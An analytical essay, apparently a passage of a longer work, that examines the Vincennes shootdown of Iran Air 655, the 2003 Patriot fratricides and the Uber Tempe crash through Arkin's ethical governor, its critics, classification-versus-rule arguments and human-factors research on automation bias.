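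One of Arkin's reasons for thinking robots could do better than people is scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already expect. He cited the Vincennes, whose crew Fogarty had suspected of this, and wrote that robots "need not be vulnerable" to such distortion. He also argued that robots feel no fear or anger and can combine more information faster. Because they do not have to protect themselves, he argued, they can wait when unsure of a target, at the risk of losing a machine rather than a soldier if it turns out to be hostile.

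The point about self-protection fits the two shootdowns well. Rogers fired to defend his ship, and the Patriot crew fired at what they took to be a missile aimed at their radar. An unmanned launcher could have waited without risking a crew. But air defences usually protect other people too, so there would still be a reason to fire early. The Vincennes was in the Gulf partly because Iran had Silkworm missiles that could hit merchant ships, and the Patriots' job was to protect troops.

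Most of Arkin's evidence about human failings concerns misconduct rather than misidentification. He relied heavily on a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The men on the Vincennes wanted to obey their rules and believed they were obeying them, so the survey is weak evidence about whether a machine would have identified the aircraft correctly.

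Scenario fulfilment is only one explanation of what went wrong aboard the ship. The mix-up over track numbers may have started the reports of a descent, and the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had not succumbed to scenario fulfilment.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's proposed safeguard is an ethical governor, software that checks a robot's decision to attack before the robot can carry it out. He named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype with funding from the Army Research Office and ran it in simulation.

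The governor sits between the robot's weapons and the control program that proposes its actions. Before the governor checks an action, the perception system classifies the target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and assigns a number, λ, for how certain that classification is. If λ is below a threshold, τ, set before the mission, the governor blocks the robot from firing, although the robot can move to get a better look.

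If λ is high enough, the governor converts what the robot has perceived into simple logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It first checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a single match blocks the attack. It then checks them against obligations, which are orders to attack particular kinds of target, such as enemy convoys. If none applies, the robot does not attack, even if the target is lawful.

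The last check concerns harm to bystanders. The governor searches through the available weapons and the points from which the robot could release them, looking for the combination that destroys the target with the least other damage. The prototype ranked targets from 1 to 5 by military importance. A target ranked 1 justified no collateral damage at all, while a target ranked 5 could justify a high level. The full rule is:

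The system may fire only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and expected collateral damage is within the limit for that target.

If any condition fails, the governor cancels the attack and reports which constraint blocked it. The laws of war are kept in long-term storage that nobody can change without a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement change from mission to mission, and the design lets operators override constraints.

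The team described two simulations. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the strike. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still have died.

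Both simulations began after the drone had identified its target, correctly and with confidence. Identification was the hardest step for the crews of 1988 and 2003. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in the fog of war was a major assumption of their research.

### Applying the governor to the three cases

If the Vincennes had carried a governor, the outcome would have depended on the source of the governor's classification. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so a governor working only from the recorded data would have had an unknown aircraft with a civil code, climbing at an ordinary speed. Its certainty that this was a fighter should have been low, and it would have held fire. The stray military code would not have affected its classification, because that code never entered the main system's record of the airliner. To that extent Arkin is right, since a computer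 using those data would have avoided the crew's particular mistakes.

The same governor would also have held fire against a real F-14 sending a civil code with its radar off. Crowe and Fogarty both took that possibility seriously. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often such attacks occur and how much damage they do.

But the crew had entered the label "F-14" into the system by hand. If the governor had treated that label as certain, it would have allowed the launch, because no prohibition would have applied to attacking a fighter that was closing on the ship, and an order to defend the ship would have met the requirement for an obligation. If it had blocked the launch, officers as sure as these were might have overridden it.

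In the Tornado case, by contrast, the machine's classification was wrong and the operators accepted it. A governor on that Patriot would have received the class "anti-radiation missile" and applied the rules for such missiles, which permitted firing. It could have helped only if the classification had come with a reliable estimate of its uncertainty, and no such estimate appears in the published findings.

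| Event | What the machine held | What people did | What a governor would probably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct code, speed and altitude, but no aircraft type | Labelled it an F-14 and reported a dive | Held fire on the recorded data, or fired on the crew's label |
| Tornado | A false missile label | Accepted the label and fired | Allowed the launch |
| F/A-18 | A false ballistic missile | Readied the launchers without examining the track | Allowed the launch |
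| Uber crash | Changing labels, never "pedestrian" | Looked away from the road | Nothing useful, since it can only block actions |

The Tempe crash shows a limit of the governor idea. A governor prevents harmful actions, but the Uber car failed by not acting. Uber's action suppression even resembled a governor, because it held back a drastic manoeuvre while the system checked whether the manoeuvre was needed. Doing nothing is usually the safe choice for bystanders when the system is a weapon, but it is dangerous when the system is a car heading towards a pedestrian.

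The Uber crash also casts doubt on the claim that machines escape scenario fulfilment. The software was not subject to fatigue or to the stress that Navy doctors blamed for the misreadings on the Vincennes, yet it kept treating Herzberg as a bicycle that would stay in its lane while its own data showed her crossing. Preventing a machine from persisting in a wrong classification is a separate engineering problem, which the governor does not address.

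### Sharkey's objection: the missing perception

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, criticized the governor on this ground in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He called it a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. It had no sensors of its own and could not tell a combatant from a civilian.

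He gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal. It checks the signal against a database and, if the radar is not friendly, dives on it. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or is on the roof of a school, so it may match the signal correctly and still attack the wrong place.

Sharkey doubted that better sensors would be enough. Programmers need a definition they can turn into code, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He also thought that human-level discrimination, with the common sense it requires, might not be computable. In air defence, the difference between an airliner and a fighter is easier to define but hard to measure from 20 miles away.

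He overstated one point when he wrote that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a simple logic interpreter that applied the constraints. But the interpreter could draw inferences only from the statements it received, so his main objection stands.

Arkin largely agrees with Sharkey about perception. His list of "daunting problems" includes the need for software that can distinguish combatants from noncombatants better than people can. But Arkin wants research to continue, and has called for a moratorium on use until the questions are resolved. Sharkey wants a complete ban, and better training and monitoring for soldiers who behave badly. He fears that once robots exist for other purposes, arming them will be a small step, as it was with the Predator drone in 2001.

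Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin's design includes a variable called "guilt", which rises each time the system registers an ethical violation and disables the weapon when it passes a set limit. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat. He argued that words such as "guilt", "humane" and "ethical" could persuade politicians and generals that a machine reasons morally when it only follows instructions. The criticism is fair, although renaming the variable would not change how well the safeguard worked.

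Arkin later conceded some of this. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, he wrote that robots with moral agency do not exist and will not for a long time, "if ever". He used "autonomy" to mean only that people delegate decisions to a machine they have programmed in advance.

### Matthias's objection: whose rules, and who checks them

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought the comparison with Watt's governor was misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but an army at war may want loose limits on its robots. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argued that this conflict of interest would make effective control impossible under Arkin's design.

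That conclusion is too strong, since armies do sometimes accept restraints that put them at a disadvantage. But the concern about incentives is valid, because whoever chooses the certainty threshold in a war will be under pressure to set it low.

Matthias gave a more specific example in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Arkin's book reproduces rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes an enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory a legitimate target. Matthias read the second as covering civil aircraft too, which would make an airliner both protected and a target. He concluded that such rules contradict each other and cannot serve as binding instructions for a machine.

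The governor is designed to handle this by checking prohibitions first and letting any prohibition override an order to attack, so the rule protecting civilians would win. But that rule can take effect only if the system has already identified the aircraft as civil. The crew of the Vincennes did not intend to attack an airliner, so a rule against doing so would not have stopped them.

Matthias also objected that military officials write such rules in secret, and that neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code. His other main concern was that a robot would carry out whatever its programmers had allowed, whereas soldiers sometimes disobey immoral orders. He pointed to people who did so under the Nazis and during the Arab Spring. This is a serious argument about atrocities and dictatorships, but it has little bearing on the shootdowns, where the people firing believed they were right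 to do so.

### Arkin's replies and the standard of comparison

Arkin has answered his critics mainly by narrowing his proposal. In a printed debate about a ban, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but said that lethal robots should have only limited uses. He suggested high-intensity warfare between states and specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. In such settings a machine would need only "bounded morality", rules that cover the situations it was designed for.

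The restriction makes the governor more plausible, but it would not have excluded the Patriot. Patriot batteries were built for a narrow task and used in a war between states, yet they destroyed two friendly aircraft because objects from outside that task flew into range.

In his 2017 chapter, Arkin repeated the argument from the Vincennes almost word for word. He also acknowledged that ethical rules tend to be abstract and imprecise and often conflict. He described British research that aims to prove mathematically that a system picks the most ethical plan available, though such a proof cannot show that the system has identified its target correctly. He judged the field to be at a very early stage and said battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away".

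Other philosophers have defended parts of Arkin's case. *Robots and Respect* argues that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually allow, but that something remains wrong with the practice. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* concedes that parts of Arkin's architecture are dated but defends his standard that an autonomous weapon need only perform better than the average human soldier.

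That standard is reasonable, but these cases cannot show whether a machine meets it. A fair test would give trained crews and software the same tracks and count the false engagements and missed threats for each. Arkin's simulations did not test identification. The Patriots' 2003 record of two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements includes errors by both the software and the people who trusted it. The Vincennes case allows a direct comparison of a crew and its computers, but only for one aircraft, and the computers never had to identify it.

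## The view that the rules were sound and the classification was wrong

The second explanation of the disasters is that the rules were reasonable but gave terrible results because a person or software had misclassified an object. Few people would object to a rule that lets a warship shoot at an attacking fighter, lets a missile battery shoot at a missile diving on its radar, or makes a car brake for someone in its path.

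In the Persian Gulf on 18 April 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Wainwright made the same kind of decision with a correct classification. An aircraft kept closing on the ship, in much the same waters where the Vincennes later shot down the airliner, and did not respond to repeated warnings. The Wainwright fired and damaged it. According to the Department of Defense report, it was an Iranian F-4. On 3 July, Captain Rogers fired at an aircraft that seemed to be behaving in the same way, but it was an Airbus.

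Rear Admiral Fogarty's recommendations fit this view closely. He found that Rogers and Rear Admiral Less had chosen the correct rules of engagement and applied them properly, and he asked for no changes to them. To improve identification, he asked the Navy for a fleet-wide scheme for sorting aircraft in crowded skies, and suggested live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and send civil codes.

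US Central Command took a similar line on the Tornado when it cleared the Patriot crew and blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification.

### What a proof about the rule would guarantee

Suppose engineers prove mathematically that a weapon never fires on a track unless the track carries the label "hostile". An ethical governor with a perfect rule-checker would give a guarantee of this sort. Now consider a harmless track. If the weapon fires on it, the track either had the hostile label or did not, so the chance of a false engagement is the sum of two parts:

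P(fire) = P(fire and hostile label) + P(fire and no hostile label)

The proof makes the second part zero. The first part remains, and it is a product:

P(fire) = P(hostile label) × P(fire, given the hostile label)

The false-engagement rate can't fall below that product, and the proof puts no limit on it. If the system always fires on tracks labeled hostile, the second factor is 1, so the false-engagement rate equals the rate at which harmless tracks get the wrong label.

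The same reasoning applies to missed hazards. Even if a car is proven to brake for every object it predicts will enter its path, it can still hit a person whose movement it predicts wrongly.

Even a very small error rate matters when a system encounters enough harmless objects. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war and about 60 Patriot fire units, which gave Patriots millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights. A system that handled 99.995 per cent of flights correctly and fired only on tracks labelled hostile could still have that record.

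A designer can try to reduce the first factor by requiring two sources to agree. If each source mislabels one harmless track in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same track once in a million. But if the second source is wrong whenever the first is, both will still mislabel one in a thousand.

In the F/A-18 shootdown, agreement between two Patriot batteries misled their operators. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the second battery reported a missile seconds after the first and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But both batteries used Patriot equipment, so the same error could easily occur in both. Admiral Crowe had a similar doubt about the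 Vincennes, where three men supported the coordinator's belief that the airliner was descending. He was not sure that they had reached that conclusion independently.

### Where classification ends and the rule begins

The main objection to this view is that labeling an object is partly deciding when to act. Somebody decided how broad Patriot's missile category should be, and somebody decided that the Vincennes should assume an unknown aircraft was an enemy. Uber's engineers made an object's predicted motion depend on its label. These choices helped determine when the systems would fire or brake, though none looks like a firing or braking rule.

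The British board of inquiry did not treat the rules and the classification as separate. According to the Ministry of Defence, it faulted the rules of engagement for failing to prevent a friendly aircraft from "being classified as an Anti-Radiation Missile". The board therefore seems to have expected the rules to govern how a crew classified a track as well as what it did next.

Ladkin (2019) made a related criticism of Uber in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He argued that because the software restarted an object's trajectory whenever its label changed, it could not have a rule to act on anything on a collision course, whatever it was. He thought a decent hazard analysis would have exposed this. Ladkin relied on a press account published before the final report and probably overstated the gap in Uber's categories, but his point about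 trajectories agrees with the NTSB's technical study.

A rule based on movement alone would also depend on its inputs, so the argument about proofs would apply to it too, with "on a collision course" in place of "hostile". In Tempe, though, it would have used better evidence, because the lidar's positions were accurate even though the labels were wrong.

Defenders of the view can rightly reply that the distinction still helps in deciding what to repair, and Fogarty used it that way. But it is hard to call a rule sound without knowing how often the labels it relies on are wrong. Hawley reports that engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He considers nearly automatic firing reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where there is more clutter and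 objects are easier to confuse.

Army tests had already shown that Patriot's labels could be wrong. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system's users nevertheless continued to believe it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. An instruction to trust the system was reasonable only if that belief was true.

### What to assume about an unidentified object

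Some harmless objects get a wrong label, while others never get a definite label at all. The default decides what happens to the second group. For a harmless track facing a weapon:

P(treated as hostile) = P(wrongly labelled hostile) + d × P(left unidentified)

Here d is 1 if unidentified tracks count as hostile by default and 0 if they do not. A commander or designer can change d without improving any sensors.

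On the Vincennes, d was 1. The operator who labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast was following an instruction that censors removed from the published report. Crowe defended the assumption, writing that Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft was connected with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and "The proof never came." But an airliner has few ways to supply that proof if its pilot is not listening to the ship.

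Recent experience seemed to support the default. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But these figures cover only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in one week that July, and most airliners were presumably easy to recognise and never challenged.

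Fogarty proposed that Washington tell Iran that American forces would presume aircraft flying to or from its airspace over the Gulf to be harmless only if they crossed above 25,000 feet. Small aircraft and helicopters would have to announce their intentions by radio. Flight 655 was cleared only to 14,000 feet and would not have met the altitude requirement, so Fogarty also wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the water. General Crist rejected the proposed message because officials were already raising the relevant matters through ICAO.

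Uber's default was close to the opposite, as its software ignored unidentified objects outside the car's path. A weapon with an equivalent default would protect bystanders by leaving unidentified aircraft alone, but in a car this default leaves a pedestrian unprotected until she is almost in front of the car.

Patriot's defaults did not consistently favor holding fire. According to CNA, the system did not fire on White's F/A-18 while it was tracking the jet as an unknown. But its criteria for classifying a target as a missile treated a missing IFF reply as evidence, so they counted against any friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

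### Crowe and Crist on the Vincennes

Crowe thought that removing the F-14 label would not have saved Flight 655, which counts against the view that a wrong classification caused its loss. The aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he doubted that the crew would have acted differently or learned anything more in the time they had.

Much of Fogarty's report supports him. It lists sixteen grounds for the decision to fire. The reports of a military code and a descent were false, and the F-14's ability to carry missiles mattered only if the aircraft was an F-14. Most of the other grounds were true of the airliner or concerned the general situation, such as the lack of an American fighter to inspect the aircraft.

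The F-14 label did matter to Less, who agreed to the engagement from Bahrain. According to Fogarty, Less agreed because the Vincennes had identified an F-14, the aircraft was inbound, and he had told the ship to warn it. Without the label, Less would have been approving an attack on an unidentified aircraft. He might still have agreed, but the request would have looked much weaker.

Crist gave the false information more weight than Crowe did. He amended one of Fogarty's opinions to say that the identification supervisor's announcement and the entry of "F-14" into the system had formed a "positive, authoritative identification". In his account, the men running the air picture were convinced from then on. He also thought the report of a dive bore directly on the decision and may have been pivotal.

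Crowe disagreed about the importance of the reported dive. He argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was low enough to attack the ship in the distance that remained, whether it was climbing or descending. He accepted that a report of descent might have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming, but thought it unlikely to have been decisive.

The best evidence on this question is that Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, even though he had the F-14 label, Less's agreement and his adviser's request to engage. The label was therefore not enough to make him shoot at that distance. By the time he fired, the aircraft was about ten miles closer and he had heard that it was diving. Crowe's explanation relies mostly on the shrinking distance and Crist's on the dive. Because the two coincided, the record cannot show which one led him to fire.

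A weakness in Crowe's argument about the label is that he imagined removing it while leaving the rest of the morning much as it was. If scenario fulfilment explains the false descent, as Crist believed, the coordinator misread the altitude because he was sure he was watching an F-14. Without the label, there might have been no report of a dive, and someone might have followed up the call of "possible COMAIR". If the descent came from the reused track number instead, Rogers could have heard about it under either label. Crowe gives good reasons to think the default could have led to the shootdown on its own, but they don't show that the F-14 label made no difference.

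### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows whether the victims would have escaped if a single thing had been different. "Default" means the treatment of an object whose identity is uncertain.

| Event | Change only the label | Change only the default | Change only the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Yes, if the crew had labelled it an airliner; disputed, if they had only dropped "F-14" | Probably not, because the F-14 label had replaced the default | Yes, if Rogers had needed to detect radar emissions or wait for an attack |
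| Tornado | Yes | Probably, if the system had left a doubtful track as "unknown" | Probably, if the crew had had to wait |
| F/A-18 | Yes | No, because Patriot was not firing on unknown aircraft | Not under the standby rule; probably, if the Air Force had had to approve the launch |
| Uber crash | Probably, if the label had stayed at "pedestrian" | Unclear | The car would still have hit Herzberg, but more slowly |

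The F-14 label and the crew's default assumption that unknown aircraft were enemies may each have been enough to cause the shootdown of Iran Air 655. If so, correcting only one of them would not have prevented it. Rogers had looked for radar emissions at 20 miles, and a stricter rule requiring them before he fired would have prevented the shootdown by itself. But an F-14 can fly with its emitters off, and a rule that made ships wait for the first shot would have left them open to another attack like the one on the Stark.

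The Tornado entries rest largely on the British board's judgments about the missing IFF reply and the likely effect of waiting. The entry for the default is less well supported. A Patriot crew had no authority to fire on an unknown aircraft, so classifying the Tornado as "unknown" would probably have saved it, but nothing in the published findings shows that the software could detect when a classification was uncertain.

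The rules changed twice, once before the F/A-18 was shot down and once after. The standby order that followed the Tornado's loss did not prevent the second shootdown. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Had that rule applied on 2 April, the request to fire would have gone to people outside the batteries when, by CNA's account, an airborne radar plane was reporting the jets as friendly. Hawley records no further Patriot launches in the war. He adds that the change "took Patriot out of the fight", because approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, and that luckily no more missiles came.

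In the Uber case, a steady "pedestrian" label would have let the software project Herzberg's path from her walking speed, even away from a crosswalk. Projecting the movement of unknown objects by default might also have helped. The software labeled her "other" continuously from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, so it would have had most of a second of positions showing her approaching the car's lane. But it discarded those positions when the label changed to "vehicle", so the car might have begun to slow and then stopped slowing.

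Changing only Uber's braking rules would not have made the car brake in time to prevent the collision, though a slower impact might have saved Herzberg's life. The change seems to have had little downside, at least at low speed. Uber told the NTSB that in tests at up to 25 miles per hour, false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second pause.

Leaving Volvo's own automatic braking switched on would probably have helped more, but it doesn't belong in the table because Volvo's system had its own sensors and labels as well as its own rule. The NTSB (2019) said in testimony prepared for a Senate committee that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy. Ladkin was more sympathetic to Uber on this point, because engineers who run two safety systems together have to check every way the two might interact, which he called potentially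 "a monster task".

The F/A-18 shootdown fits the view best. The false missile label was decisive, the default played no part, and the only rule change likely to have saved White would have left troops exposed to real missiles. But the launch was also unintended, which the wrong label does not explain. The Tornado shootdown fits nearly as well, because the label was again decisive and the crew followed its rules. However, the British board had good reason to criticize those rules and the breadth of the category that produced the label.

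This view only partly fits Iran Air 655 and the Uber crash. The Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner, but their ship's default might have led them to fire on it anyway. Uber's software never labelled Herzberg correctly, but its engineers had made that mistake far more dangerous by letting a label override what the lidar had measured and by delaying braking after the software detected the danger.

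## The view that people were given a supervising task they could not do

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, start from the same lapses that Rear Admiral Fogarty and the NTSB recorded, but ask whether other people in the same position would have done better. They argue that the disasters happened because designers and commanders asked people to check a fast, complicated system, which required more attention than humans can give. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had too much to follow, while the operator of the Uber car had almost nothing to do for most of her trip. Patriot crews went from having almost nothing to do to having too much within about a minute.

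### Overload on the Vincennes

While Flight 655 was in the air, the Vincennes was fighting at least two groups of Iranian gunboats. One of its gun mounts had jammed, so the ship was turning hard to keep the other pointed at the boats. A full-rudder turn at 30 knots made it heel sharply. Admiral Crowe, in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report, said that Rogers also had a helicopter in the air that had come under fire, was commanding two frigates as well as his own ship, and was ready to take charge of American aircraft flying in from outside the Gulf. Rogers had three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat, but General Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute of that to decide.

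Rogers kept his large screen on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger. The ship had four of these screens, each 42 inches square, showing a flat map. Each track on the map had a symbol, a line for its course and speed, and a tag of up to 24 characters, but the screens did not show its current altitude. So the senior officers could see the mistaken tag "F-14", while the climb that might have made them doubt it appeared only on the small readouts at individual consoles. Crowe suggested that the Navy consider adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens, which would have contradicted the reports of a dive.

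Rogers had no display of the altitude, so he depended on what people told him over a busy voice circuit. The air-warfare adviser could have checked the tactical information coordinator's reports of a dive, but he also had duties as a radio talker, which Fogarty's inquiry recommended removing from that post. Crowe wanted better discipline on the circuits and a senior person to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire.

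Rogers had weakened one check himself by moving his best air-warfare officer from the consoles to the seat beside him and putting a less experienced officer in his place. Crist thought the move was sensible and its effect hard to foresee, but it left nobody senior at the consoles to question the petty officers' reports. The adviser accepted those reports unchecked, which showed too much trust in his colleagues rather than in a machine.

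Overload explains well why Rogers did not look at the aircraft's altitude himself. It also fits the fact that some of the crew of the USS Sides, which was not in a gun battle, recognised the airliner. Overload is a less convincing explanation of the coordinator's actions, because following aircraft was his main job and his own display showed the correct altitude.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

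Crist asked the Navy to consider a programme that would test how stress affects crews on ships like the Vincennes, with peak overloads built into battle simulations. Soon afterwards, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), whose psychologists studied both training and displays. One experimental display plotted a track's recent movements, including its altitude, and showed the evidence for and against it being a threat. An officer using it would have seen Flight 655's climb as a rising line, without having to compare altitudes from memory.

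Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins (1996), in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness*, tested the display on experienced naval officers, who worked through simulated peacekeeping scenarios with and without it. With the display, the officers identified more of the critical tracks early, needed less discussion to clarify the situation, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

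The experiment is good evidence that the equipment caused part of the difficulty and that designers could reduce it. It is weaker evidence about Iran Air 655, because a crew could take more defensive actions against real threats, and so miss fewer of them, but still fire on just as many airliners.

### Boredom and panic at the Patriot console

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, sent an email asking how to establish vigilance at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email led to the study Hawley directed on the Patriot shootdowns.

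In Hawley's account, automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for rare failures. Watching for something that almost never happens is tiring, and attention drops. Each uneventful day also makes checking seem less necessary. When something does go wrong, operators who have taken little part in the work have no current picture of the sky and must build one in the minute they have to decide. They have also had little practice at difficult cases, because those are rare.

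Hawley thought Patriot's design made this worse. Its automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence how the system chose and attacked targets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using that mode, but it changed its mind because of Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automation. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

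Hawley says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting how many errors they will make or when. A warning that predicts only the kind of error will look right after almost any accident, and it is not evidence that two shootdowns were more than the Army should have expected.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Hawley's account of automatic mode closely, since the tactical director ordered launchers to ready without realising that the system would then fire by itself. The Tornado shootdown fits it less well, because a crew member had to authorise the launch and so was more than a monitor. Hawley answers that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew has too little training to question it. Training before the war consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills", which prepared crews to carry out a procedure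 quickly but gave them little practice in judging whether the system was right.

Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, yet he recommends longer training with difficult cases, which makes sense only if people can learn to do the job tolerably well. The Army taught later crews to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Those results could mean the task is too hard or the training was still too short.

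Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples of organisations that stay reliable in dangerous work. They show that people can manage complex systems safely, but the comparison with Patriot crews is imperfect. Air traffic controllers and deck crews handle real aircraft all day and soon learn of their mistakes, whereas a Patriot crew may wait months for its first real missile.

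### The Uber operator's attention

The NTSB blamed automation complacency in Tempe, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of the test route. The operator had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console when the trip began. As the car approached Elaine Herzberg, the operator looked towards the phone for what the NTSB called "an extended period", until the last second. The agency found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. The company had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one.

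The Uber operator's phone use complicates this view. Most people find it hard to keep concentrating on the road, but according to the NTSB she was distracted throughout the trip, so her attention did not lapse after a long period of watching. Complacency from earlier trips could still explain why looking away felt safe to her. If the NTSB was right that an attentive operator could probably have helped, the task was not impossible in the final seconds either.

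The human-factors view is stronger as a claim about many operators over many months than as a claim about any one operator, who could have put the phone away. A company that employs people to watch a car drive itself correctly, shift after shift, should expect some of them to stop watching. Uber's software still relied on the operator to be watching, because it gave her no signal when it recognised an emergency and paused before responding.

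### What experiments on automated advice have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, which resembles what happened in the Tempe crash. It can also make them act on a machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. Some followed the aid's advice even when it contradicted their training and fully accurate instruments.

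Later work suggests that better machines can make worse supervisors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote, found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a machine errs at a rate e, and its supervisor catches a share c of the errors, the two together fail at the rate

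e × (1 − c).

In a hypothetical example, engineers cut a machine's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Because the supervisor now rarely sees an error, he or she catches only 50 per cent of them, down from 90 per cent. The rate of uncaught errors then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, so a tenfold improvement in the machine only halves the rate of failures. The real loss of vigilance might be smaller or larger.

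Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

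People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got them all right. But switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice.

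In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey, and this time they considered good and bad advice separately. The results on AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

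| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the machine. This is the best experimental evidence that military training can help, though it cannot show which part of the training was responsible. The comparison group's practice scores were little better than guessing between two answers, so the cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. The difference remained after adjustment for these scores. The cadets also had more experience with AI, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

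The high rate of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is harder to trust. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. It says the analysis was limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds carried AI advice, which gives about 520 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it.

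The cadets also switched more often when they had read that the adviser, human or AI, was extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they had read that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The study treats this as good calibration. But tested and untested advisers in the experiment were equally likely to be wrong, so the description carried no information. Patriot crews, too, had heard that their system was reliable. When people adjust their trust to what they hear about a machine's testing, their safety depends on the accuracy of that information.

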